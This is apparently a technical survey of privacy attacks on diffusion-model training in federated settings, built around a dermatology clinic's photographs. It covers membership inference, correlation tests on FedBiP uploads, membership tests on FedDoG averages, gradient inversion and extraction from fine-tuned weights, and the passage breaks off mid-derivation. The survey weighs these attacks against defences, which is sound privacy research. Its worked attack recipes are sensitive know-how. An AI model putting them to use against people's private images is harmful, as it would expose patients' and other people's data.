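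An outsider can't run the tuned model's denoiser directly, but the public original was a good substitute. Lian and colleagues used noise produced by each model and compared maps of where the tuned denoiser's cross-attention concentrated at the start of generation. The maps were nearly the same, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.89 even after 300 passes through the training images.

The full attack therefore inverts an image with the public model, feeds the resulting noise and the image's caption to the tuned model, and measures how far the generated image is from the original. A small distance counts as evidence that the image was used for tuning. Lian and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion v1.4, which they tuned separately on each of four image collections. From each collection, they held back about as many images as they used for tuning.

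| Images | Number used for tuning | AUROC, random starting noise | AUROC, inverted noise | True-positive rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokémon drawings | 416 | 0.557 | 0.824 | 14.0% |
| Text-to-image-2M | 500 | 0.728 | 0.892 | 21.6% |
| Flickr photographs | 1,000 | 0.573 | 0.762 | 16.0% |
| MS-COCO | 2,500 | 0.622 | 0.905 | 21.8% |

On MS-COCO, the attack correctly identifies 545 of the 2,500 training images and wrongly flags 25 of 2,500 images that were not used in training. Its AUROC averages 0.846 over the four collections. The best earlier attack that also uses only finished images reaches 0.703 and needs extra data to train stand-in models. Attacks that query the denoiser directly do about as well as the new one but need more access.

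The tuning was fairly long, with 36 passes through the Pokémon drawings and 60 through each of the other three collections. In further tests, the attack got stronger with more passes. The largest collection also has the highest AUROC. This doesn't show that larger sets leak more, because the collections also differ in content, but a client with a few thousand images can't rely on the size of the collection to protect them.

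The results depend heavily on the captions. When Lian and colleagues replaced the original MS-COCO captions with ones another model wrote from the images, the AUROC dropped to 0.635 and the true-positive rate to 5.6%. A clinic that captions every photograph with a template such as "a dermatoscopic image of a melanoma" would make the wording easy to guess. But a caption that 100 photographs share may not help the model retrieve any one of them, and the experiments don't cover that case.

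The attacker doesn't need the exact base model. Inverting with Stable Diffusion 2.1 instead of v1.4 barely weakened the attack, and SDXL-turbo, a less closely related model, still gave an AUROC of 0.769. Defences had a modest effect. Lian and colleagues combined random cropping and flipping with a filter that skips an image during training once the model shows signs of memorising it. On MS-COCO, this lowered the AUROC from 0.911 to 0.867 and the true-positive rate from 22.9% to 17.9%.

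It's less clear how much of the attack's success comes from the leftover signal. Adding random noise destroys most of the information in a latent, whereas DDIM inversion is roughly reversible, so its output can carry much more of the image than an ordinary z(T) does. The attack might work equally well on a model whose schedule ends in pure noise. Lian and colleagues didn't test such a model, though doing so would have separated the two explanations. Their results are stronger evidence for a difference in how tuned models respond to their training images than for the leftover 7% of signal as the cause of the attack's success.

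### Recognising a photograph in FedBiP's upload

FedBiP doesn't tune the generator, so there is no tuned model to attack in this way. But its server receives the noised latents, which expose the client's data more directly. Neither FedBiP nor *Noise as a Probe* measures what those latents reveal, so the estimates below are independent calculations from the noising formula.

Suppose the server's operator already has a photograph of a melanoma and wants to know whether it is in the clinic's collection. This isn't far-fetched if the operator is a hospital that once referred the patient. The operator encodes the photograph as a latent c and compares it with an uploaded vector u by multiplying them number by number, adding up the products and dividing by the length of c:

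score = (c₁u₁ + c₂u₂ + … + c₁₆₃₈₄u₁₆₃₈₄) / ‖c‖

If u is unrelated to the photograph, the products mostly cancel, and the score is roughly normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If u is a noised version of the photograph, the faint copy in u matches c at every position, which raises the mean to 0.068 · ‖c‖. A latent with unit variance has a length of about √16,384 = 128, so the mean rises by 0.068 × 128 ≈ 8.7 standard deviations, to a score that noise alone would practically never produce.

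Blending photographs makes them harder to detect in the noise but doesn't prevent detection. When two are mixed half and half, each has half the amplitude, and the shift is about 4.4 standard deviations. A threshold that wrongly flags 1% of unrelated photographs would then catch 98% of those in the mix. FedBiP draws its mixing weights at random, and averaging over them lowers the detection rate to 94%.

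These figures assume the operator knows which latent to check. In FedBiP's experiment on DomainNet, a client has 16 labelled latents per category, so the operator would have to try all 16. Keeping the total risk of a false match at 1% then requires a stricter threshold. The operator would still recognise about 92% of the client's photographs, partly because each one also serves, on average, as the partner in one other blend. If FedBiP-L sends ten latents per photograph, each with fresh noise, recognition becomes almost certain. FedBiP's bell-shaped histogram doesn't rule out recognition of this kind.

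The most doubtful assumption in this calculation is that unrelated latents have little in common. Close-ups of skin share a pinkish background and often a dark spot in the middle. The operator can remove much of this resemblance by estimating an average lesion latent from public images and subtracting it from both c and the signal expected in u, but this also removes part of the signal. If the average accounts for half of a typical latent's power, the shift falls from 8.7 to 6.2 for a single photograph and from 4.4 to 3.1 for an even blend. The test would then catch about 78% of evenly blended photographs at a 1% false positive rate, provided the operator knows which latent to check. Any remaining resemblance between lesions would cause extra false matches.

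The operator also needs essentially the same picture with the same crop. A second photograph of the same lesion would match less closely, but its colour and layout might still be similar enough to raise the score.

Another assumption is that FedBiP adds noise to its latents up to the last step of the standard schedule, as its formula indicates. Everaert and colleagues note that some fast samplers start at step 981 instead of 1,000. If FedBiP's clients stopped adding noise at step 981, slightly more of the image would remain, and the shift would be 9.8 instead of 8.7.

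*Guiding Diffusion Models with Fine-Grained Conditions and Semantics-Preserving Sampling* (2026), which presents a successor to FedBiP called Espresso, gives FedBiP's upload on DomainNet as 10.04 megabytes. At four bytes per number, 160 latents of 16,384 numbers plus the concept vectors total almost exactly that. The client therefore seems to send every latent in full, without averaging or compression that would weaken the match.

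### Why the server can't rebuild the photograph

Recognising a photograph takes much less information than reconstructing it. The standard formula for the capacity of a noisy channel limits how much information can get through. For each number in the latent, the limit is ½ · log₂(1 + signal-to-noise ratio) bits. With 16,384 numbers and a ratio of 0.00468, the total is

16,384 × ½ × log₂(1.00468) ≈ 55 bits

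An even blend of two unrelated latents has half the power of one, so the limit drops to about 28 bits. Those bits describe both photographs, which leaves roughly 14 for each.

Fourteen bits are enough to pick one photograph out of about 16,000. Even 55 bits hold only seven characters of plain text, whereas a compressed photograph of this size usually takes tens of thousands of bytes. The server could use Stable Diffusion to build a convincing lesion around the few surviving features, but the added detail would come from what the model learned about images in general, not from the patient.

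The limit applies to any method of attack, provided the latents have unit variance on average. The actual leakage is probably lower, since real images concentrate their power in a few coarse features instead of spreading it evenly. Ten latents per photograph would raise the limit tenfold, to a few hundred bits, which is still far too few to describe a picture. The limit does not cover what the concept vectors reveal, since they carry no noise.

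Pooling many latents can also expose facts about the collection. *Proto-LeakNet* (2025), a paper on tracing synthetic faces to their generators, points out that the average of the noised images at the last step is still proportional to the average of the originals. A server that averages a clinic's 300 latents cancels most of the noise and keeps the shared signal. The result might reveal the typical skin tone in the clinic's photographs without identifying anyone.

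### What makes the noise useful

In FedBiP's ablation, the noised latents raised accuracy on DomainNet by 5.9 points. Work by Everaert and colleagues suggests why. They found that models tuned to a style often miss its colours and backgrounds, because generation starts from noise without the faint signal that was present in training. They measured simple statistics on a small set of target images, such as the average and spread of the pixel values, and used them to add a matching signal to the starting noise. The generated images then fitted the style better, with no further training. FedBiP's latents probably supply a similar signal from a client's images.

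If so, the useful part may be what the client's images have in common, and the server may not need a separate latent for each image. Espresso partly tests this. For each category, the client blends two to four latents at a time and adds noise up to the last step. It then summarises the results as a Gaussian mixture, a set of average vectors with a spread around each. The server draws new starting noise from the mixture. Without Espresso's other components, this raised accuracy from 64.00% with plain prompts to 67.43% on DomainNet, and from 70.90% to 77.26% on PACS.

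Espresso also relies on visual inspection for its privacy evidence. The mixture's average vectors look abstract and noisy when decoded into pictures, and the paper concludes that they pose a minimal risk. But a copy of a photograph at 7% strength would be invisible in such a picture too, and the correlation test could still find it. Averaging dilutes each photograph's trace by an amount that depends on how many latents go into each average.

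A client could instead add more noise. *Improvements to SDXL in NovelAI Diffusion V3* (2024) describes how SDXL was retrained on almost pure noise for a commercial image generator, to get rid of the brightness problem. In Stable Diffusion, the noise at the last step has about 15 times the amplitude of the signal. NovelAI found that a ratio somewhere between 136 and 317 was enough to stop its model from expecting an image's average in the noise. Its pictures were about four times as large as FedBiP's.

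At a ratio of 136, the shift for an evenly blended photograph would fall from 4.4 to about 0.5, and a test with a 1% false-positive rate would identify only about 3% of the clinic's photographs. But if the model can no longer recover even the average colour from the noise, the client's latents would be little more useful than random ones, and most of FedBiP's 5.9-point gain would probably disappear along with the leak.

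## FedDoG: sending an average instead of tuning the model

FedBiP's upload carries a trace of every photograph, which makes it both useful and recognisable. FedDoG, which Tong and colleagues published in November 2026, uses neither the noised latents nor the trained vectors. Each client sends one average over all its images, and the server feeds it to a public generator through a public image-conditioning adapter. If the generated images match the client's data as well as FedBiP's do, clients don't need to fit anything to their images.

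### How an average steers the generator

The client passes each image through a frozen CLIP image encoder, which outputs 1,024 numbers, and scales the result to length 1. It then takes the mean m of these vectors r₁, …, r_n and splits it into a length and a direction:

m = (r₁ + … + r_n) / n,  ρ = ‖m‖,  r\* = m / ρ

CLIP gives similar images similar directions, so r\* captures what the client's images have in common. The length ρ, called the concentration score, measures how alike they are. Identical vectors would give ρ = 1, while vectors pointing in different directions partly cancel, which lowers ρ. On DomainNet, ρ is 0.81 for the quickdraw doodles and 0.50 for the paintings. The client sends r\* and ρ, a total of 1,025 numbers, and needs no labels. This took 1.9 seconds per client in Tong and colleagues' tests, compared with 317 seconds for FedBiP.

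The server runs Stable Diffusion v1.5 from ordinary random noise, with a prompt that names the category. An adapter called IP-Adapter adds a second cross-attention step for r\* next to the one for the prompt:

output = Attention(text) + λ · Attention(image),  λ = ρ^γ / (ρ^γ + (1−ρ)^γ)

With γ = 2, the value used for DomainNet, λ is 0.95 for quickdraw and 0.51 for paintings. The doodles resemble their average, so the generator can follow it closely. The average of the paintings resembles no particular painting, so a weaker influence allows more variety.

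The server then uses CLIP to compare each generated image with all the category names, and keeps the image only if the intended category matches clearly better than any other. Otherwise it tries again, up to 50 times, and then keeps the best attempt.

In a second version, FedDoG-C, the client sends a separate average and score for each category. The clinic would send one pair for its melanomas and another for its dermatofibromas. This requires labelled photographs, and each average covers fewer of them.

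### Captions and descriptions

Other systems also leave the generator frozen but send something else. *Federated Generative Learning with Foundation Models* (Zhang, Qi and Zhao, 2023) proposed the caption-based system that FedBiP was compared with. Clients can send just their category names, or they can send embeddings of captions that a captioning model writes for each image. With equal numbers of synthetic images, captions raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.2 points on four sets of everyday photographs.

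Captions can reveal details of private images. One published caption is "a man kneeling down holding a fish in the grass", and a caption of a clinic photograph might mention a tattoo. Embedding the caption offers little protection, because a server with the same text encoder can embed guesses until one matches. The privacy tests of Zhang and colleagues use category names, so they don't cover this risk.

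With a single upload, captions also raised accuracy on the skin-lesion dataset DermaMNIST from 34.16% to 66.79%. The higher score may not reflect better recognition of lesions, because about two-thirds of the images are common moles and a classifier that always answered "mole" would score about the same.

In *FedDEO* (Yang, Su and colleagues, 2024), each client trains a "description" of each category with the usual noise-prediction loss. These descriptions resemble FedBiP's category vectors but are much larger. Tong and colleagues put FedDEO's upload at 1.18 million numbers for 20 categories, or about 59,000 per category, which is more than three times the size of one photograph's latent. A description that large, fitted to 16 images, could hold details of individual images.

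In their own test on all 345 DomainNet categories, Yang and colleagues reached 36.08% accuracy, compared with 28.60% using category names alone and 36.89% using pooled real images. To check privacy, they generated images for categories involving faces, licence plates and books, and found that these shared only style and subject matter with the originals. As with FedBiP, comparing generated images with the originals can't show that the upload itself is safe.

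### Accuracy with equal numbers of images

Tong and colleagues compared these systems on 20 DomainNet categories, with one client per domain and 16 images per category. Each system in the table gave the server twice as many synthetic images as the clients held. All rows give accuracy in per cent except the last, which gives CMMD, a distance between real and synthetic images based on their CLIP features.

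| Client's images | Category names only | FedDEO | FedBiP | FedDoG | FedDoG-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipart | 56.39 | 57.07 | 65.73 | 76.20 | 78.44 |
| Infographics | 27.81 | 26.60 | 31.06 | 36.54 | 36.72 |
| Paintings | 55.17 | 54.09 | 54.06 | 58.19 | 59.24 |
| Quickdraw | 6.48 | 5.37 | 17.77 | 33.40 | 35.97 |
| Real photographs | 84.51 | 83.87 | 79.84 | 80.69 | 84.82 |
| Sketches | 49.87 | 48.55 | 58.67 | 63.77 | 63.03 |
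| Average accuracy | 46.69 | 45.93 | 51.19 | 58.13 | 59.70 |
| Average CMMD | 2.90 | 2.89 | 2.13 | 2.02 | 1.70 |

FedDoG outperforms FedBiP in every domain, and its upload is about 5,000 times smaller. It scores 68.75% on PACS, against 61.31% for FedBiP, and 60.32% on OfficeHome, against 58.78%. FedDoG-C scores higher still, with 75.48% on PACS and 63.93% on OfficeHome.

Much of this lead comes from the filter, though. With the adaptive λ but no filter, FedDoG scores 54.23% on DomainNet, three points ahead of FedBiP, but falls behind it on PACS (58.82%) and OfficeHome (57.03%). With a fixed λ and no filter, it scores 51.09% on DomainNet, level with FedBiP. The filter runs on the server and doesn't depend on the averaging, so FedBiP could use one too, but the comparison doesn't include a filtered FedBiP. The equal budgets also count only the images kept, and FedDoG generated 8,479 images to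 keep 3,840.

FedDoG has the better average CMMD only because of quickdraw (2.57 against FedBiP's 3.97) and sketches (1.41 against 1.65). FedBiP's images are closer to the real ones in the other four domains. CMMD may also favour FedDoG because FedDoG steers and filters its images by CLIP features.

FedDEO does no better here than plain category names, although it beat them by 7.5 points in its own paper. Perhaps 16 images per category are too few for it, or the training settings didn't suit it.

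An average can probably replace tuned inputs for everyday objects, which the generator can already draw. Lesions are harder, and Tong and colleagues didn't test any medical images. One average over all the clinic's photographs can't convey how a dermatofibroma differs from a melanoma, so FedDoG would depend on the generator and the filter to distinguish them. FedDoG-C could convey some of that difference. Tong and colleagues suggest replacing CLIP with a medical image encoder, but the server would then also need an adapter trained on that encoder's output.

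### Why FedBiP scores lower than in its own paper

Chen and colleagues reported 67.82% for FedBiP on DomainNet with ten synthetic images for each real one, and 61.51% with two, the ratio Tong and colleagues used. The ratio therefore accounts for 6.3 points of the difference and leaves 10.3 unexplained.

Different categories explain most of the remaining drop. Chen and colleagues used 10 categories from the earlier work on captions, such as airplane, clock and pizza. Tong and colleagues took the dataset's first 20 alphabetically, which include similar categories such as airplane and aircraft carrier. About nine-tenths of the remaining drop comes from two domains. FedBiP falls from 54.06% to 31.06% on infographics and from 51.09% to 17.77% on quickdraw, while the other four domains change by about four points or less.

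Tong and colleagues seem unlikely to have reproduced FedBiP poorly in general. They got higher accuracy from it than the FedBiP paper reports, by 4.7 points on PACS and 8.2 on OfficeHome, where both papers use the same categories and the twofold budget can be matched. On infographics, the accuracy of DENSE, a system in which clients upload trained classifiers, also fell by 22 points between the two papers, almost as much as FedBiP's. The evidence is weaker for Quickdraw, where DENSE lost only 14 points and FedBiP lost 33.

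### Finding one image in an average

The server can multiply r\* by ρ to recover the exact mean m. Tong and colleagues tested whether a server that already has an image could tell from m that the image was in the client's collection. In their attack, the server generates images from the upload and averages their CLIP vectors to get μ, an estimate of what the client's images are typically like. It then gives the candidate's vector z the score

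(z − μ) · (m − μ)

which is high when the candidate and the client's mean depart from μ in the same direction. To judge whether a score is high enough, the server builds mock averages with and without the candidate and compares how well each kind explains the score. The table gives the AUROC.

| Images per category | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedDoG, DomainNet | 0.528 | 0.519 | 0.499 | 0.500 | 0.502 |
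| FedDoG-C, DomainNet | 0.761 | 0.691 | 0.603 | 0.556 | 0.535 |
| FedDoG-C, OfficeHome | 0.847 | 0.743 | 0.608 | 0.557 | 0.528 |

In an average of n images, each image has a weight of 1/n, so a candidate makes up half of the average when n is 2 but only about 3% when n is 32. The random variation from the other images also shrinks as n grows, but only as 1/√n, so the candidate becomes harder to detect. In *A Simple Presentation of Robust Membership Inference Attacks*, Gaucher, Linder and colleagues (2026) analyse an idealised case in which each record has d independent features with equal spread. Their analysis implies that, for an exact average, membership raises the score by about √(d/n) standard deviations.

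By the same arithmetic, client averages leak less than class averages mainly because they contain more images. The number of images tested on DomainNet implies that this experiment used 10 categories, so a client with two images per category had 20 images in its average. The AUROC of 0.528 is close to the 0.535 for a class average of 32 images.

For very small categories, the measured figures understate the risk. Suppose the clinic has two photographs of dermatofibromas, with vectors a and b, and the server holds the first. The server can compute 2m − a, which equals b. Every CLIP vector in the system has length 1, so the result has length 1 if the server's photograph was one of the pair, and almost certainly some other length if it wasn't. Apart from rounding, this test is close to perfect, whereas the published attack reached 0.761 and 0.847. The test also gives the server the other patient's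 vector. If the clinic has only one photograph of a diagnosis, m is that patient's vector, and the server can tell because ρ = 1.

In *Parametric Feature Transfer*, Beitollahi, Bie and colleagues (2024) trained a generative model on pairs of images and feature vectors, then used it to rebuild recognisable versions of small photographs, each from its vector alone. When clients sent statistical summaries of many vectors, the images rebuilt from these summaries were about as close to the originals as pictures the attacker already had. They also offer a version with formally calibrated noise, which FedDoG lacks.

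Even for large averages, an AUROC near 0.5 shows only that this attack does little better than chance. Haghifam, Smith and Ullman (2025), in *The Sample Complexity of Membership Inference and Privacy Auditing*, prove that matching an attacker who knows the population fully sometimes takes far more reference data than the client has. Most practical attacks use reference data only to set a threshold, so they may miss leaks that a better-informed attacker would find. The attack on FedDoG uses synthetic references and treats all directions in CLIP's feature space alike. A server with thousands of public lesion images could learn which directions vary least and give them more weight.

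The idealised formula gives an AUROC of about 0.90 for the clinic's 300 photographs if all 1,024 features carry independent information, and 0.66 if only 100 do. These figures are only a rough guide, because real CLIP features are far from meeting the formula's assumptions. *How Much Does Each Datapoint Leak Your Privacy?* (Azize and Basu, 2024) shows that an average leaks more about records that lie further from the rest of the data, so a patient with an unusual lesion is at greater risk.

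Like pooled latents, an average over many images still reveals facts about the whole collection, and here the server can read them easily. CLIP puts text and images in the same space, so the server can take the dot product of m and the vector for a phrase such as "dark skin" to get the average similarity between that phrase and the clinic's photographs.

The attack targets only the upload, not the images the server generates from it. Tong and colleagues show some generated images beside real ones but don't count near-copies. Copies seem unlikely when the average blends 300 varied photographs and the generator was not trained on any of them. For a category with a single photograph, though, ρ = 1 makes λ = 1, so FedDoG-C applies the adapter at the formula's maximum strength to a vector that describes one patient's lesion.

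## Rebuilding images from the gradients of shared diffusion training

FedBiP and FedDoG leave the generator's weights unchanged, and each client uploads only once. In ordinary federated learning, clients instead train or tune one diffusion model together, sending the server updates over many rounds. A server that keeps these updates can try to reconstruct the clients' images from them, an attack called gradient inversion.

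### What a gradient gives away

*GUIDE* (Carletti, Foggia and colleagues, 2025) describes the two standard ways to compute an update. In single-step training, the client calculates one gradient on one batch of images and sends it. In multi-step training, the client trains locally for several steps and sends the total change in the weights. The attacker in most of this research is an honest-but-curious server, which analyses whatever it receives but still follows the protocol, so clients can't detect the attack.

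In the simplest case, the server can recover the image exactly from the gradient. Suppose a layer multiplies an input x by a weight matrix W and adds b. If δ is the gradient for b, the gradient for W is δ times x, so dividing the gradient for W by δ gives x. With two images in the batch, the server receives only the sum of two such products and can't separate them by division.

Deeper networks don't allow this shortcut, so the server searches instead. It starts with a random image, computes the gradient that image would have produced, and adjusts the pixels to bring this gradient closer to the client's. For a diffusion model, it looks for the image x̂ that minimises

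distance( ∇‖ε − ε_θ(√ᾱ_t · x̂ + √(1−ᾱ_t) · ε, t)‖², g )

where g is the client's gradient and ∇ is taken over the weights θ, which the server knows.

### Using the model to find its own training images

*Gradient Inversion of Federated Diffusion Models* is the first full study of this attack on diffusion models. Huang, Hong and colleagues (2024) first adapted two attacks built for classifiers, but on 128 × 128 images both recovered only roughly the right colours and no recognisable object.

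One reason is that the server has to search over such a picture's 49,152 pixel values, and many wrong settings produce a gradient somewhat like the right one. The other is that a diffusion gradient depends on more hidden quantities. With a classifier, the server has to work out the image's label, which it can often read from the last layer's gradient. There is no label in the diffusion case, but the gradient depends on the timestep t and the noise ε, which has as many values as the picture.

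The new attack, GIDM, narrows the search by using the diffusion model that the clients have trained, which the server already has. In the first phase, the server runs the model's sampler on random noise to generate an image, such as a face, and computes the gradient that image would have produced. It then adjusts the starting noise instead of the pixels, so every candidate is a plausible face. The colours match early and the outlines follow slowly, but details of the hair, face and background remain wrong after many more iterations. This phase is also slow, since each iteration may require a thousand sampling steps.

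In the second phase, the server takes the resulting face and adjusts its pixels directly, without the sampler. In one example, the first phase took 8,000 iterations and the second 1,500.

Huang and colleagues tested GIDM on celebrity faces from CelebA and bedrooms from LSUN, using a pixel-based diffusion model trained for 50 rounds. The table gives their results when the server knows the noise and timestep. SSIM measures structural similarity and is 1 for identical images. LPIPS measures perceptual distance, so lower values mean the images look more alike.

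| Attack | Faces, SSIM | Faces, LPIPS | Bedrooms, SSIM | Bedrooms, LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted classifier attack, DLG | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| Adapted classifier attack, InvG | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| GIDM, first phase only | 0.71 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| GIDM, both phases | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.99 | 0.003 |

The final pictures are almost indistinguishable from the originals. The model was presumably trained on the same images the server was trying to recover, so some of the success could come from memorisation instead of the gradient. The second phase is evidence against memorisation as the main explanation, because it raises the score for the bedroom images from 0.54 to 0.99 without using the model as a generator.

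### When the server doesn't know the noise

In ordinary training, the client draws the noise and timestep itself and does not need to reveal them. The server has them only if it chooses them and sends them to the client, an unwise design that is easy to avoid.

Huang and colleagues designed an attack for clients that keep the noise and timestep private, in which the server fits both along with the image. The server keeps a score for each possible timestep and uses the highest-scoring one. It alternates between adjusting the image and timestep for 50 iterations and adjusting all three for 50, because changing the noise constantly would destabilise the search.

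This worked only partly in the 2024 experiments. On 32 × 32 everyday photographs from CIFAR-10, it reached an SSIM of 0.54, compared with 0.25 for the better of the two adapted attacks. Larger images remained difficult to reconstruct. The later version, *GIDM* (2025), assumes by default that the noise is private and reports near-identical 128 × 128 reconstructions.

The 2025 version also shows that, of the two unknowns, the timestep matters more than the noise. If the server guesses the timestep at random and never corrects it, the reconstruction is close to random pixels. Doing the same with the noise still produces a face, but without its details. A wrong timestep probably does more damage because it changes how much of the image is assumed to remain in the denoiser's input.

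Both versions rebuild one image from one gradient. Their models work on pixels and are trained from scratch, so it's uncertain how well the attack would work against a hospital tuning Stable Diffusion. But the size of the search would offer little protection, because the server would only have to find the latent of a 512 × 512 photograph, which has a third as many numbers as one of GIDM's 128 × 128 pictures.

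### Low-rank updates

Clients that tune a large generator together would probably use LoRA, which shrinks each upload and hides part of the gradient from the server. For a layer with weights W₀ + BA and full gradient G, the client sends only GAᵀ and BᵀG. Standard LoRA starts with B at zero, so in the first step BᵀG is zero and only GAᵀ carries information about G.

Badiya, Manna and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Privacy Promise*, tested whether such updates still reveal images. Their target is a vision transformer, a classifier that cuts a picture into patches and assigns it a label. Unlike a diffusion model, it can't generate images. The attacker uses a separate image generator to keep the candidates realistic, much as GIDM uses the diffusion model.

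With ordinary LoRA gradients, the attack often put recovered patches in the wrong places. LoRA freezes the positional embeddings, the numbers that encode each patch's position in a transformer, so their gradients never reach the server. Badiya and colleagues had the server specify a modified model with extra, trainable positional embeddings in the later layers. On single CIFAR-10 images, the average peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of pixel accuracy, then rose from 15.77 to 25.91 decibels, equivalent to a fall in typical pixel error from 16% to 5% of the full range. A plain grey picture would score about 12 decibels, so the attack on ordinary LoRA gradients was only modestly better than no attack.

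(Huang and colleagues report 79.49 decibels for GIDM's faces, but on a different scale. They use a peak pixel value of 255 with errors that seem to come from pixels between 0 and 1. If so, the comparable figure is about 31.)

The improvement therefore comes from changing what the clients train. Badiya and colleagues still call the server honest-but-curious, because it announces the architecture in advance and the modified model is slightly more accurate. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition that excludes any server that modifies the model. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* itself distinguishes its attack from *MineGrad* (2026), another attack on LoRA training, in which the server tampers with the weights. For a client, this distinction matters less than asking why the server wants particular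 parameters trained.

The experiment is relevant to generators because it shows that a low-rank update isn't private merely because it is small. Lowering the rank from 128 to 16 didn't remove the leak, and the modified model still gave the attacker an advantage of more than 10 decibels. The result doesn't show how well a server could invert a diffusion model's LoRA updates. The server would also have to find the noise and timestep, which would make the attack harder, but it would have a far better generator to guide the search. Many newer denoisers are transformers too, so a server could try the same trick with positional embeddings, but Badiya and colleagues didn't test such a denoiser.

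### Larger batches and longer training

GIDM's experiments don't vary the batch size. The 2024 paper gives a formula for batches, but it assumes all the images in a batch share the same noise and timestep. Normally each image has its own, so every added image increases the number of unknowns.

The evidence on batch size comes from classifiers. In her doctoral thesis, *Detecting Vulnerabilities of Heterogeneous Federated Learning Systems*, Huang (2026) inverted gradients from a small network that classifies handwritten digits. An attack by a single server worked with up to four images per batch and began to fail at eight. Badiya and colleagues found a similar decline with LoRA. The table gives their reconstruction quality in decibels, with the faces at 64 × 64 pixels.

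| Images per gradient | 1 | 4 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, modified model | 25.91 | 20.97 | 13.71 | 11.83 |
| Faces, ordinary LoRA | 12.48 | 11.00 | 10.80 | 10.63 |
| Faces, modified model | 22.44 | 17.25 | 12.79 | 11.89 |

When the gradient is computed over 32 images, the CIFAR-10 reconstructions are no more accurate than a grey picture. The number of images at which reconstruction fails depends on the attack and the network. Carletti and colleagues trained a diffusion model to clean up the output of an existing attack, which improved reconstructions from classifier updates computed over 256 photographs. That attack relies on the classifier's fully connected layers, so it may not work on a denoiser.

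Multi-step updates blur the images in much the same way. When each client trained on 16 images over several steps, the attack on the modified model reached 13.1 to 13.6 decibels, about the same as with a single gradient over 16 images.

Secure aggregation, in which clients mask their updates so that the server learns only the sum, also acts like a larger batch. With four clients and one image each, Badiya and colleagues measured an SSIM of 0.59, against 0.63 for a single client with four images. Four clients with four images each gave 13.5 decibels, close to the result for a batch of 16. So secure aggregation helps a good deal when many clients take part, but not much when three or four hospitals train together on small batches.

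Training over many rounds helps the attacker. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) lists attacks that accumulate leakage across rounds. Huang's thesis shows that having several gradients from the same images helps in another setting, where several servers run the same training task. By pooling what one client had sent them, the servers recovered digits from batches of 64.

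A rough count suggests that keeping the noise private would help protect the dermatology clinic's photographs if it tunes Stable Diffusion with LoRA. Suppose each upload covers all 300 photographs. The upload has about 1 million numbers, and the latents have 4.9 million. If the server knows the noise, five rounds give it more numbers than unknowns. If the clinic keeps the noise private, each round adds another 4.9 million unknown noise values, so the unknowns always outnumber the uploaded numbers. Full fine-tuning removes this protection because each upload has up to 860 million numbers. Even with LoRA, private noise doesn't guarantee protection, because the count ignores what the server can guess from knowing what lesions look like.

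### How likely the attack is to work in practice

Valadi and colleagues are sceptical of gradient inversion in general. Even when the attacker had the gradient of a single image and its correct label, the attack recovered little from modern classifiers at 224 × 224 pixels. One network, Swin-T, leaked coarse structure and colour, while reconstructions from others were nearly pure noise. Three object detectors also resisted the attack when clients trained them in the normal way.

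These results don't settle the matter for diffusion models, because Valadi and colleagues tested no generators and their conclusions exclude attacks guided by a model of what the images look like, which GIDM relies on. But one of their diagnostics helps to explain GIDM. For a detector called RetinaNet, the gradient pointed towards the true image only when the search was already close to it. Denoisers may behave in the same way, since adjusting pixels fails from a random start but works very well from the face or bedroom that GIDM's first phase supplies.

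Adding noise to the gradients is a common defence, but the noise has to be strong. In the tests by Badiya and colleagues, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 reduced SSIM from 0.79 to 0.03, while a tenth as much noise left it at 0.31. Limiting the gradient's size without adding noise barely helped (0.77). Stronger noise also made the classifier less accurate. In *Enhanced Privacy Leakage from Noise-Perturbed Gradients via Gradient-Guided Conditional Diffusion Models*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that an attacker can remove part of the protection with a diffusion model, since such models are designed to remove noise. An earlier paper by the same group, *Is Diffusion Model Safe?* (2024), reports reconstructions of up to 512 × 512 pixels, but there too the attacker uses the diffusion model against another network.

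Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers jointly trained a model to predict readmission after heart failure. The Swedish privacy authority concluded that the shared weights might expose sensitive information through gradient inversion, and the providers didn't extend the project. The pilot used tables of patient records, and experiments on images provide little evidence about whether such records can be recovered.

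A client can avoid sending gradients repeatedly by using a one-shot upload, as in FedBiP. If it joins shared training instead, private noise, large batches and secure aggregation all make gradient inversion harder. None of them protects the finished model, though, and training images can be recovered from LoRA weights alone.

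## FineXtract: recovering training images from published fine-tuned models

FineXtract, an extraction attack by Wu and colleagues, uses the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and those of its base model, which is usually public, to recover the tuning images. Someone who downloads the fine-tuned model can't see the gradients from its training, but this difference is the combined effect of every fine-tuning step.

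### What the attacker has

Websites such as Hugging Face and Civitai host tens of thousands of tuned generators. Uploaders name the base model because others need it to run the tuned one, and some also publish the training caption. FineXtract assumes that the attacker has the weights of both models and the caption, but none of the training images. The attacker might want medical photographs or faces, or might be an artist looking for evidence that an uploader tuned a model on their paintings.

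Earlier attacks relied on other information. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a 2023 attack in which researchers trained 16 models on random halves of CIFAR-10 and generated about 1.05 million images. To find the 1,280 training images among them, they had to compare the output with the training set, which an outsider doesn't have. FineXtract needs the training images only to score the result afterwards.

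### Extrapolating past the tuned model

The attack starts from an assumption about what tuning does. Let p be the distribution of images that the base model generates and q the distribution of the private images. Wu and colleagues assume that the tuned model's distribution is a blend of the two:

p_tuned(x) ∝ p(x)^(1−λ) · q(x)^λ

λ lies between 0 and 1 and grows with the number of training steps. At 0 the model is unchanged, and at 1 it generates exactly the private distribution. The blend multiplies probabilities, so an image is likely only if it is reasonably likely under both distributions. An ordinary mixture would instead draw some images from p and the rest from q.

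Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The gradient of a log-probability is called the score, and it points in the direction in which an image becomes more probable. For the blend,

∇log p_tuned = (1−λ) · ∇log p + λ · ∇log q

A denoiser's noise prediction is the score multiplied by a negative number that depends only on the noise level. The attacker can therefore get the scores of p and p_tuned by running the two models, and solve for the score of q. In terms of predicted noise, the solution is

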